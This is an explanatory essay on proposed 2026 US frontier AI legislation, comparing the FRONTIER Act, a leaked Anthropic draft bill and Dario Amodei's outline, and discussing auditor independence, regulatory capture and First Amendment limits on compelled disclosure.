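The main proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it grew out of their draft Great American AI Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The bill would require "large" developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year to check that they follow it, according to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation. "Very large" developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether the framework is good enough. A Commerce Department official would license these organisations. Penalties for developers could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

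The yearly audit alone would resemble the FCC's comparison of a station's logs with the station's own forecast, since a developer that promised little could pass easily. The continuous assessment is more valuable because it could find that the promises were inadequate. But the developer would still choose and pay the organisation, and much would therefore depend on how strictly the Commerce Department handled the licences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) favours outside auditing partly because governments then don't have to supply all the technical expertise, though the Commerce Department would still need enough to recognise a bad auditor.

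Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records matter because an auditor who arrives months after a decision can examine only what somebody kept.

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

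### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would also require outside evaluation, but on much looser terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

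A ban on result-based pay would not stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. Gujarat's factories could choose a more lenient auditor the next time, so they didn't need to pay more for a clean report. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators under this system to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

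The draft would also make it hard to act on an evaluator's warning. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

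Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

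A developer that has had to negotiate with officials who won't explain their rules has good reason to want a court involved. ARI reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. But Congress could require clear reasons and a quick appeal without making the government win a lawsuit before it could stop an imminent danger.

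Hashim says the draft has better provisions on developers' security and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Amodei's November outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much tougher system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test the most advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Stanton reports that the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

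The outline also calls for risk assessments, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. Its most important provision for evaluators would require every leading developer to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has already done this voluntarily, but a legal duty would prevent it from withdrawing the access and would cover rivals that never agreed. Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. Employee-like access would not include a right to publish, so a law would have to guarantee that separately.

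This outline is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's October draft, because it replaces self-certification with licences and would not require the government to seek a court order first. But an outline is easier to write than a bill, and most of the trouble with the October draft came from its details.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan for regulation was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by backing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related concern about Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September. He noted that Anthropic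 was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Unlike Sacks, who was attacking a call for regulation, Karpf thinks regulation is needed but does not want Amodei in charge of it.

The suspicion of capture is more convincing for some parts of the outline than for others. A limit on the pace of progress could protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began. A duty to admit evaluators would burden Anthropic as heavily as its closest rivals, and Congress could exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its tiers. Licensing evaluators carries a different risk, because large consulting firms could find licences much easier to get than a small non-profit would.

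Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Can the government make developers disclose test results?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish a risk assessment forces it to express the government's view of its product.

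Courts have usually let governments require businesses to disclose factual information. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state could require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers where their meat came from.

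Developers have a better precedent in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court blocked that part of the law because it probably forced the companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that the meaning of "catastrophic risk" is just as controversial, and that a safety framework contains many opinions about it.

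This argument is fairly strong against a duty to declare a model safe or dangerous, but much weaker against a duty to report which tests the developer ran, how the model scored and whether an outsider checked the results. Those are facts about a product, although people can argue about what they mean.

A law could avoid much of the difficulty by having the evaluator report the findings. The developer would have to admit the evaluator, but it wouldn't have to say anything it disbelieves, and it could publish a reply if it disagreed with the report. It might still object that the inspection was an unreasonable search or that the report revealed its trade secrets. Courts generally accept inspections of businesses if the rules limit the inspectors' discretion and the company can challenge a demand before complying.

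In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered trade secrets in the health and safety data that pesticide makers had to give the government before they could sell their products. The Court held that a company had no right to compensation for disclosure if it had handed over the data knowing that the government might disclose them, but that it might have such a right if the government had promised secrecy. An AI law would therefore be less open to compensation claims if it made clear to developers from the start what evaluators could publish.

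The free-speech objection is stronger when evaluators examine what a model says about politics, religion or other disputed subjects. A government could use such evaluations to press developers for answers it liked, much as broadcasters feared the FCC would press them for programmes it liked. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting compulsory evaluation to specific capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. But a law that narrow would not address gradual harms, such as growing dependence on chatbots.
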